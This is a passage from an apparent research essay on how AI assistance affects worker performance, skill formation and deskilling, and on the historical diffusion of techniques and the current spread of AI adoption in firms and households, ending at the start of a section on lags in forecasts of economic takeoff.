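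The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). That difference is too small to support any conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

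They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that access to models multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks. The most reasonable interpretation is that the models helped, but probably only modestly.

As the weeks passed, participants with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. That would make sense if much of what the novices lacked was somatic skill, which is easier to pick up from watching someone's hands than from reading instructions. On the one task with enough successes to check, participants who used the models more did no better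 than those who used them less.

### Conversation, judgement and manual work

The table compares the main studies by kind of work. The last column is a rough judgement of how soon a user would notice that they had followed bad advice.

| Work | Study | Model | Result with the tool | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 | 15% more problems resolved an hour | Minutes |
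| Conversation | Ni and colleagues | Qwen, early 2024 | Faster and better rated, but no fewer repeat contacts | Minutes to days |
| Judgement | Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | No average effect detected; weaker owners did worse | Months |
| Judgement | Abaluck and colleagues | In use in early 2025 | Little or no improvement, according to doctors on site | Days, if ever |
| Judgement | Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Better records; no clear effect on patients | Days, if ever |
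| Manual work | Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | No significant effect on completion | Hours to weeks |

The oldest and weakest model produced the clearest gain, so model strength can't be the main reason the results differ. The cause may be the speed of feedback, or it may be that only the two customer support assistants had learned from records of the same job in the same company. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a clinic's assistant on the decisions of that clinic's own best doctors. If it worked as well as the support assistants did, slow feedback would not be the main obstacle.

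*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) offers a closer comparison for manual work. It also compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, but on computer tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks with an expert score. The studies differ in other ways, but together they strongly suggest that models are much better at helping novices answer questions about laboratory work than at helping them do it.

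Better models will probably change some of these results. A model that gives fewer bad recommendations would be more useful in a clinic, and one that asks more questions before giving advice might have done less harm to the weaker Kenyan owners. In manual work, better text answers would not give novices practice with their hands, and Hong and colleagues suggest that they may need a different kind of tool, such as augmented reality that shows them what to do as they work.

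### When the tool does the task alone

In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so some of the novices must have left out or overruled correct answers. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Trials of AI assistance can therefore underestimate a model's ability. As models improve, the simplest way to get a good answer may be for users to interfere less.

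Companies already use AI to handle easy cases without a human. A customer who contacts Taobao talks to a chatbot first and reaches a human agent only if the chatbot can't solve the problem, so the agents in Alibaba's experiment got only the problems it had failed to solve. If a company gives its chatbot more of the work, the measured benefit of the AI assistant that helps its agents might shrink, even though AI is doing more in total.

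A model can take over a task completely only when everything it needs is already on a screen. In Kano, someone still had to examine the patient and decide what to write down. In the laboratory trial, a model without a robot could not have completed any of the tasks. In such work, the skill of the person who observes and acts for the model limits what it can do.

People don't always need to learn the skill themselves. A farmer whose phone correctly identifies a crop disease from a photograph can save the crop without learning to recognise the disease. But if the phone has no signal or the diagnosis is wrong, it matters whether anyone in the village can recognise the disease.

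## Whether AI weakens the training that makes experts

Most experts learned by doing simple work for someone more skilled. Surgical residents assist at operations, and junior lawyers review documents. They accept low pay because they get to see how the expert handles hard cases. If AI does the simple work instead, the expert saves money and the beginner loses the training.

Something like this has already happened with surgical robots. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites research by Matthew Beane, who found that senior surgeons using robotic systems gave residents less to do. A chief of surgery told Beane that most new surgeons lacked critical skills.

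### Work in exchange for training

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, built a growth model around this exchange. Everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts need a fixed amount of routine work, which either novices or machines can do. With each task, a novice meets another expert at random and picks up that expert's skill. A novice's skill on becoming an expert is the best skill they encountered or the quality of their own idea, whichever is higher.

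On these assumptions, society's stock of tacit knowledge, k, changes from one generation to the next like this:

next k = k × (L + ν)^θ

L is the number of routine tasks each novice does, ν measures society's capacity for new ideas, and θ reflects how widely experts differ in skill. Knowledge grows only if L + ν exceeds 1.

Cheap machines reduce L. Experts have to supervise novices, and each extra task they delegate is harder to supervise than the last. Even if novices work for nothing, an expert stops delegating when supervising one more task would cost as much as using a machine. If ρ is the machine's cost per task and c sets the cost of supervision, this happens at L = ρ/c, so knowledge can grow only if

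ρ/c + ν > 1

With c at 1, θ at one half and no new ideas, knowledge grows by about 10 per cent a generation if the machine cost is 1.2, but shrinks by at least 13 per cent if it is 0.75. Even when the condition holds, knowledge can decline if there is too little of it to start with. Novices then see little to learn and demand higher wages, so experts use more machines and the next generation learns even less.

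Firms in the model automate more than is good for society, even though each acts sensibly. Novices can't tell in advance which experts are worth learning from and have no savings to pay for training, so experts can't charge the full value of what they teach.

Ide also roughly estimated how much American growth would slow, assuming a baseline of 2 per cent a year and career stages of 20 years. If AI took over 5 per cent of entry-level tasks, annual long-run growth would fall by about 0.05 percentage points. At 30 per cent, it would fall by 0.35 points. If AI on this larger scale also raised productivity by 7 per cent, as an outside forecast predicts, output by 2055 would be no higher than it would have been without AI, and by 2100 it would be 14 per cent lower.

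Ide doesn't offer these figures as a forecast, and they depend on some rough guesses. One is that 65 per cent of growth comes from people learning existing skills. Ide got this number by averaging two estimates of how much growth comes from foreign technology and doubling the result. With other plausible values, the loss ranges from 0.006 to 0.54 points.

The estimate also leaves out any help AI gives to innovation. In Ide's equations, AI would cancel the whole 0.35-point loss if it raised the average quality of new ideas by about 10 per cent. That seems achievable in software but less so in surgery.

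AI assistants can offset part of the loss in another way. In the model, an expert less skilled than the assistant can consult it and work at its skill level, z, so output settles at z even if human knowledge declines. But novices who expect to have the assistant later have less reason to accept low pay in exchange for training, so some economies that would have kept growing stagnate instead. The assistant discourages training because its reasoning is opaque, and a novice who watches an expert use it learns only how to use it. If novices could also learn the reasoning, the assistant would no longer have this effect. Tools that catch novices' mistakes increase training, because they make supervision cheaper and experts then hire more novices.

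### When better answers leave people knowing less

People might also keep their jobs but stop studying. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Someone who studies a case learns about it and adds a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes an unusual bug and posts the solution online. That addition mostly benefits other people, so it gives the programmer little reason to make the effort. General knowledge also goes out of date unless people keep renewing it.

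Leaving out the cost of studying, the value of a decision in their model is

p × (a + b × q)

where p is the chance of getting the general part right, q is the chance of getting the case right, and a and b add up to 1. AI advice raises q. People then study less, so over time they add less to general knowledge and p falls.

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. If AI raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 while p slips from 0.9 to 0.8, the value rises from 0.54 to 0.74. If more accurate AI then raises q to 0.99 but p drops to 0.6, the value falls back to 0.60. These numbers are only illustrative. The best level of accuracy can be below the maximum because, once q is close to 1, raising it further adds little, while a fall in p reduces the value of everything else. With perfect advice nobody would study, and general knowledge would eventually disappear.

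The result depends mainly on the assumption that general knowledge comes only from human study. How strongly people cut back their effort determines whether knowledge can collapse suddenly. If a 1 per cent lower reward reduces effort by more than 4 per cent, general knowledge can get stuck at zero, and it always ends up there once AI passes a certain accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this response. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden collapse, but the best accuracy for AI is below the maximum even when people respond less strongly. If they do respond that strongly, the best accuracy in a very large community would be more than 80 per cent of the level that causes collapse, which leaves little room for error.

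Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that produces some general knowledge. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although better advice on individual cases still reduces it. They expect AI to contribute most where a computer can check the answers. It clearly contributes in mathematics now, as the proofs of autumn 2026 show. The original assumption that AI produces no general knowledge is more plausible in medicine, where testing a claim can take years. But even the version with AI-produced knowledge assumes that AI's contribution stays the same as its advice improves. If the contribution grew too, more accurate AI could leave people with more general knowledge.

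In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want. Some people would study out of curiosity no matter how much AI could tell them, which would probably keep general knowledge from falling below some level. Overlapping generations alone would not ensure this, since Ide's model includes them and knowledge can still decline.

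The critique offers some evidence of the mechanism, citing a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. But a programmer who asks a model instead may learn just as much, even though other programmers lose the public answer.

### Trials of programmers and students

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most direct trial with programmers. In it, 52 programmers completed two short tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and a randomly chosen half had an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without the assistant had made more errors and had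 to fix them on their own.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others had it write code but then asked questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and more curious people may have chosen to ask more questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what anyone would have learned over months at work.

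Larger trials suggest that the design of the tool matters too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In one, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48 per cent higher during practice but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did no detectable harm in the exam. In a trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In another, 968 people practised empathic conversation with feedback from AI, and most of the measured skills improved considerably. AI can evidently train people well when they still have to do the task themselves.

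Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more signs of relying on AI tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so anyone who hopes to qualify has a reason to learn without it.

### Doctors after routine use

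Skilled people might also lose abilities they stop practising. Doctors who perform colonoscopies can use software that marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced the software, these doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the software. A fall of a fifth would be serious for patients, but the study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

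A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used such software. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. Their odds of finding one were somewhere between 24 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher after using the software than before. A fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely for this group, but a smaller one can't be ruled out.

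The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the software, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement or decline. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the evidence about beginners is weak. Still, the software helped these doctors while they had it, though they don't seem to have learned much from it.

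### Fewer jobs for beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap had widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. They found no similar gap for experienced workers and no widespread job losses.

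AI may not be the cause of the decline in junior hiring. Higher interest rates also reduced hiring, though in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) the same economists argue that rates don't explain why beginners suffered most. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites one study in which the apparent effect of AI became much weaker after accounting for remote work, and another that found no distinct decline in junior hiring after language models appeared. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which firms more exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors.

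Under the remote-work explanation, firms may hire fewer beginners because it is hard to teach them when everyone works from home. The training would then be lost whether or not AI is responsible.

Payroll data count jobs but don't measure how much training each job provides, which can change. A junior lawyer who no longer has to review documents might spend more time with clients, or might get less help from senior colleagues. If fewer people are getting trained, the shortage of experts may not be obvious until the 2030s or 2040s, when today's beginners would have replaced today's experts.

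### If the model keeps the skill

People have to pass on their skills because they retire, but copies of a model keep whatever skill it has learned. A programmer who never learns a particular library loses little if a model can always write that part of the code. Similarly, a decline in doctors' unaided detection rates matters less if the software is always available and works well.

Ide accepts part of this reply. If AI's skill kept growing faster than human skill would have, AI would become the better source of growth. But people would be worse off if AI improved quickly enough to discourage them from learning and then stalled. AI showed little sign of stalling in mathematics or programming in 2026, but manual work may be different.

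A surgeon's skill is harder to replace than a programmer's because a model needs a robot that can do the operation. If hospitals train fewer surgeons to operate by hand, there will be fewer good demonstrations for training such robots.

Someone also has to judge the model's work where a computer can't check it. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in the skill that programmers need to find mistakes in AI's code. The Nigerian health workers were poor at choosing which recommendations to follow, and a doctor who had trained mainly by accepting a model's advice might do no better. Other models can do some of the checking, but they may miss the same mistakes.

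Know-how that nobody has recorded is most at risk of being lost. Ide cites a 1995 study of nuclear weapons by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that losing one generation of engineers could erase so much knowledge that their successors would almost have to reinvent the weapons. A model can preserve such knowledge only if someone records it while the experts are still working. If a firm stops training juniors and later discovers that its model lacks something important, the people who knew it may have retired.

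## How slowly techniques spread, and how fast AI is spreading

A few firms can master a technique, or store it in a model, while most others carry on without it. Adoption, the last of the four steps from a finding to common use, has usually been slow. AI is a technique that firms and households have to adopt, and it may also help them adopt others. Most figures on "AI diffusion" describe only how fast AI itself is spreading.

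### The S-curve for hybrid corn

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn, which gave higher yields than ordinary seed. In each state, the share of corn acreage planted with it rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. A logistic curve fitted the figures well:

share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, K is the ceiling, b is the speed and a determines how early the rise begins. Getting from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, or 4.4 years if b is 1 and 22 if b is 0.2.

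The formula let Griliches explain separately when adoption started in each region, how fast it rose and how far it got. Adoption started early and rose steeply in Iowa, while in Alabama it started years later and rose more slowly. Breeders had to develop seed for each region's conditions, and they began where they expected the largest sales. Farmers switched faster where the new seed raised their profits more.

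Different causes can produce the same S-shaped curve. A technique may spread like an infection, as in Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic model. Or everyone may know about it from the start, but those with less to gain wait until it gets cheaper. In the second case, AI that explains techniques well would do little to speed adoption, because a firm can understand a machine and still be unable to afford it.

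### When a technology arrives and how heavily people use it

A country with a single telephone exchange has adopted the telephone, but most of its people may never make a call. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn therefore developed a way to estimate the adoption lag, meaning the years from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, separately from how intensively people there use it. A simplified version of their equation is

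log of use = intensity + trend + β × log(years since arrival)

The logarithm makes use grow fastest soon after arrival. With β at 1, use grows by 20 per cent between the fifth and sixth years, on top of the general trend, but by only 2 per cent between the fiftieth and fifty-first. The shape of a country's curve therefore shows when the technology arrived, even if nobody recorded the date, and its height shows the intensity.

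Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied this method to 31 technologies and 139 countries for the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). The average lag was 41 years. Developing economies used the technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. The table gives some of the estimates, with intensity in advanced economies set at 100 per cent.

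| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Intensity in developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 99% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
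| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The average lag was about 1.1 per cent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, so lags halved roughly every 62 years. They fell faster in developing economies (1.2 per cent) than in advanced ones (0.7 per cent). Differences between technologies alone account for 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone for 28 per cent.

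The contrast between old and new technologies depends partly on the date from which each lag is measured. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a Bell Labs cell of 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, so those lags include decades in which the technology was not yet good or cheap enough to sell widely. They date each mobile network from its public launch, after the development work was done. They also kept only 57 per cent of the country estimates, because the rest were too imprecise or implied that a technology had arrived more than ten years before its invention. Still, the fall in lags is too large for these problems to explain fully.

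### Whether the gap in use is closing

Using an earlier version of these data, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries were getting new technologies sooner than they had got older ones, but using them less intensively relative to rich countries. They estimated that these two changes account for about 80 per cent of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Fink and colleagues find the same pattern for technologies invented before 1990. Developing economies used these technologies about a quarter less intensively for each century later they were invented.

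For the three technologies invented after 1990, they find the opposite. All three are mobile networks, and the data count people who live within range of a signal, so a farmer near a 4G mast who can't afford a smartphone counts in full. For mobile phones themselves and the internet, intensity in developing economies is still less than half that in advanced ones.

Wind power is better evidence of a change because the data measure electricity generated, but the estimate covers only 32 countries. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the report based on this research, calls the signs of convergence encouraging while warning that they may reflect the low cost of the newest technologies. It is too early to say that the old pattern has reversed. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner, but it is still uncertain whether people there use them as much as people in rich countries do.

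### Electric motors and the cost of reorganising

Even within a rich country, a clearly better technique can take decades to change how people work. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power companies began selling electricity from central stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920.

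In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Factories had several floors so that every machine could be near a shaft, and the whole system had to run even if only one machine was in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but little else.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this usually meant building a new factory, and the old ones still worked. Engineers and architects also had to learn to design the new ones. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to these changes.

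Reorganising can also make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from production to redesigning how the firm works. Output falls by 5 per cent while total hours stay the same. Measured productivity therefore falls, because statisticians don't count the new routines as output. If the routines later raise output by 10 per cent, the statistics show the gain but not the investment that produced it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

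Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, looked for such a curve after the arrival of the personal computer. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that she found a slight drag on productivity for four years, no significant gain until the eighth, and a peak gain of about 0.6 percentage points in the twelfth. Goldman estimates that each dollar spent on hardware needed at least $1.70 for software, data systems and reorganisation. The industries that gained most had spent heavily on redesigning their work, and they weren't always the earliest adopters.

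That timetable may not apply to AI. Computers became much better and cheaper over those twelve years, and the internet became widely available, so some of the delay was spent waiting for a better product. But Goldman also finds that businesses are reorganising around AI more slowly than they did around computers in the 1990s, even though spending on AI hardware is rising faster.

### How quickly people took up AI

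AI has reached people fast by historical standards. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares ChatGPT with earlier household technologies. A technology introduced in 1900 typically took about 40 years to reach 70 per cent of American households, and one introduced in 2000 took about 17. For a technology introduced in 2022, the trend implies about 8 years to reach 10 per cent of people and 10.5 years to reach 30 per cent. ChatGPT's weekly users equalled 10 per cent of the American population in just under 2 years, and 30 per cent about six months later.

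A free website can spread faster than a refrigerator because its users already own the device they need. For the same reason, AI spread abroad almost immediately. WIPO reports that the United States accounted for more than 70 per cent of traffic to generative AI services at launch, but only about 25 per cent a month later. People in India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico use these services more than one would expect from their countries' incomes.

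The adoption lag for chatbots has therefore been close to zero in most countries, so countries differ mainly in intensity of use. Richer countries generally use AI more, and WIPO cites poor internet access, a lack of skills and weaker AI performance in languages other than English as obstacles in the poorest ones. Economists have estimated the long-run intensity of telephone use, but there aren't yet enough years of data to do the same for AI.

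Growth in the use of generative AI at work may have slowed in the United States. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports regular national surveys, shows that 60.8 per cent of adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2026, and 40.5 per cent of workers used it for their jobs. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that use at work was 40.7 per cent in November 2025 and 45.2 per cent in May 2026. The drop since May could be due to chance or summer holidays, but the figures show no clear growth over the nine months.

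Firms' use of AI has kept rising. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, the share using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of these firms are small, so the increase could have come largely from businesses with few employees, which would barely change the results of a survey of workers.

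### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys suggest that far more than a quarter of firms use AI. One reason is that some surveys count every firm equally, while others weight firms by their number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but 56 per cent of employment (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*), and large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which is based on the Census survey, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. The weighted figure includes all of a large bank's employees, even if only one department uses AI.

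Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent said yes. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the figure rose to about 18 per cent when the bureau asked about any business function instead. Another change in wording may soon break the series again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that an executive order had led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October 2026, with a note that this was formerly called AI.

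The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms. Executives may know more than whoever fills in a government form, but Allen suggests they may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. Workers sometimes use AI without telling their managers. In the Census study, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function.

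Some samples are also unusual. Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, counts how many of its business customers pay for AI. This count misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog explains in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Kharazian gives Ramp's latest figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey gets the highest estimate, but 36 per cent of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, as Benaich notes in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026).

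| What the figure counts | Source | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Kent Applied | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | Willison | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | Harvard University | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Ramp's business customers paying for AI | Kharazian | October 2026 | 56.8% |
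| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| US workforce employed by firms that use AI | Allen | November 2025 | 78% |
| Organisations in 97 countries, according to respondents | Benaich | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

These figures are compatible. A large majority of Americans work for a firm that uses AI somewhere, fewer than half use it themselves, and most small firms don't use it.

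### How much people use it

Hours of use are a better measure of how far a technique has come into use than any of these shares. According to the Harvard University tracker, American workers spent an estimated 5.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

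Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI for many tasks, but within most occupations and tasks fewer than half of the workers use it. Of two people doing nearly the same job, one may therefore use AI and the other not, so something other than the nature of the work must be holding many people back. Similarly, 57 per cent of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

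Spending is far more uneven than use. In October 2026, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1 per cent of spenders was about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that this top 1 per cent, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, provides 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share grew from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent, so AI is starting to spread beyond programming in some firms.

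Even heavy users seem to direct most of the work themselves. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that businesses' AI use holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does. Agents that worked around the clock without direction would produce a flatter pattern. But the data can't rule out long autonomous tasks that people start on a weekday, and a few firms could be using autonomous agents heavily without changing the overall pattern.

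### Productivity so far

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten said that AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Workers report that AI saves them time. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a series from the same surveys as the Harvard tracker, shows savings rising from 1.6 per cent of all working hours in early 2025 to 2.2 per cent in early 2026. The 2026 figure is a little under an hour in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. An executive could miss a change of 2 per cent, since sales and staffing vary more than that in an ordinary year. Workers may also spend part of the saved time on longer breaks or on work that doesn't add to output.

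They may also overestimate the savings. In August 2026 they reported saving 2.1 hours for every 5.3 hours they spent using AI, which implies they finished that work about 40 per cent faster. In customer support, where researchers had records of each chat, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a gain of 15 per cent. If that figure applied to all the hours in which people use AI, total output would rise by only about 0.8 per cent. At present, the small share of working hours in which people use AI limits its effect on productivity at least as much as the size of the gain per hour does.

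Surveys of users give more favourable results. Princeton Info's *Census Bureau: AI takes a bigger role in business* cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 71 per cent of small businesses that used AI said it had increased their productivity. A business could say yes after a very small improvement. The figure also leaves out firms that don't use AI, which may include some that tried it, found it useless and stopped.

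In the Census data, firms that use AI in more functions and invest more in it perform better commercially. AI may cause some of this, but successful firms also have more money to spend on new tools and better managers to introduce them, and a correlation isn't enough to separate these explanations. A stronger test would compare similar firms before and after a change that only some of them made, as the customer-support studies did with individual workers. If the J-curve applies to AI, firms that will gain later could do worse at first, so the test would need to run for several years.

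### Whether AI helps other techniques spread

AI could spread quickly without making other techniques spread faster. A firm might use it to write emails but keep all its old equipment and methods. In Nelson and Phelps's catch-up equation, AI speeds the spread of other techniques only if it raises φ, the speed at which ordinary practice absorbs existing knowledge. A survey of AI users doesn't measure φ.

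WIPO expects some effect of this kind because language models make technical information easier to find, interpret and adapt to local conditions, but it offers no measurements. The argument is plausible where people lack information, but slow adoption often has other causes. For example, WIPO attributes the slow spread of electric vehicles partly to charging networks and electricity grids, which someone has to pay for and build.

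The most direct evidence comes from software. Programmers often keep using an old version of a programming language for years after a better one comes out, because upgrading a large program is tedious and can break it. In August 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company's AI assistant had cut the average time to upgrade an application to Java 17, a version from 2021, from about 50 days of a developer's work to a few hours. He also said that Amazon had upgraded more than half of its working Java systems in under six months. Amazon sells the assistant, so it had a reason to publicise its best results.

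Google has reported a smaller gain. In a 2025 study of 39 code migrations there, a language model generated about three quarters of the changes, and the three developers in charge estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand. The study had no comparison group. Even this smaller gain would speed up adoption, because in each case the better method already existed and the main obstacle was the work of switching to it.

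Software is probably the easiest case, because automated tests can catch many mistakes, as they did in the port of Bun. Both companies also employ many good engineers. A small hospital with a thirty-year-old records system may have no tests and nobody who remembers how the system works, and its staff can't stop using it while someone finds out.

Compliance work has some of the same advantages, since much of it is reading rules and preparing documents. A model could, for example, help a food company show that a new process meets safety standards. But the regulator still has to review the application, and if AI makes applications easier to write, regulators may receive more of them and take longer to review each one. φ would rise only if approvals became faster, which depends on the regulator's capacity as well as the applicant's.

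Installation is harder to speed up. Software can design a solar array or a factory layout, but electricians and builders have to put it in place. Faster design saves little time here, just as faster drug design saves little when each test takes years. A shortage of electricians would make the wait longer.

AI may have more scope to speed adoption through training. If people could learn to run new equipment as quickly as new customer-support agents improved with an AI assistant, firms would have one less reason to put off buying it. But the customer-support study and the clinical trials measured how well people did existing work, and none tested whether an organisation adopted a new technique sooner. The Kenyan farming trial may provide better evidence, because it will record which new practices farmers take up.

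Researchers could test the question more widely by comparing techniques that firms adopt mainly by changing software and documents with techniques that need new buildings and equipment. If AI helps people adopt techniques, the first group should have begun to spread faster since about 2023, especially in firms that use AI heavily. The effect might appear in only one part of the S-curve. Better explanations from AI could make adoption start earlier or go faster without raising the share of firms that eventually adopt, because the firms that hold out longest often have a good reason not to adopt.

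AI could also slow the spread of other techniques for a while. Firms have a limited number of engineers and managers who can run a reorganisation, and the ones working on AI can't install a new production line at the same time. If the J-curve for AI is as deep as it was for computers, some of the lost productivity may come from other improvements that firms put off.

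## What the lags mean for forecasts of takeoff

In a capability takeoff, AI systems improve very quickly, probably because they help to build their successors. In a growth takeoff, the economy's output rises much faster than before. Either could happen without the other. A company could build a model that outperforms every human researcher while most firms keep working as they do now. Anton Korinek, who leads research on AI's economic effects at Anthropic, points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Americans still spend only about 5 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, so wider use of today's models could raise output for years even if AI stopped improving.

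### A chain of lags

Suppose a typical technique takes 5 years to discover, 10 to develop and 15 to come into common use. These numbers are illustrative, but they are within the range that historians and economists have measured.

| What AI speeds up | Discovery | Development | Adoption | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Discovery, ten times | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 25.5 |
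| Development, twice | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Adoption, twice | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| All three | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 13 |

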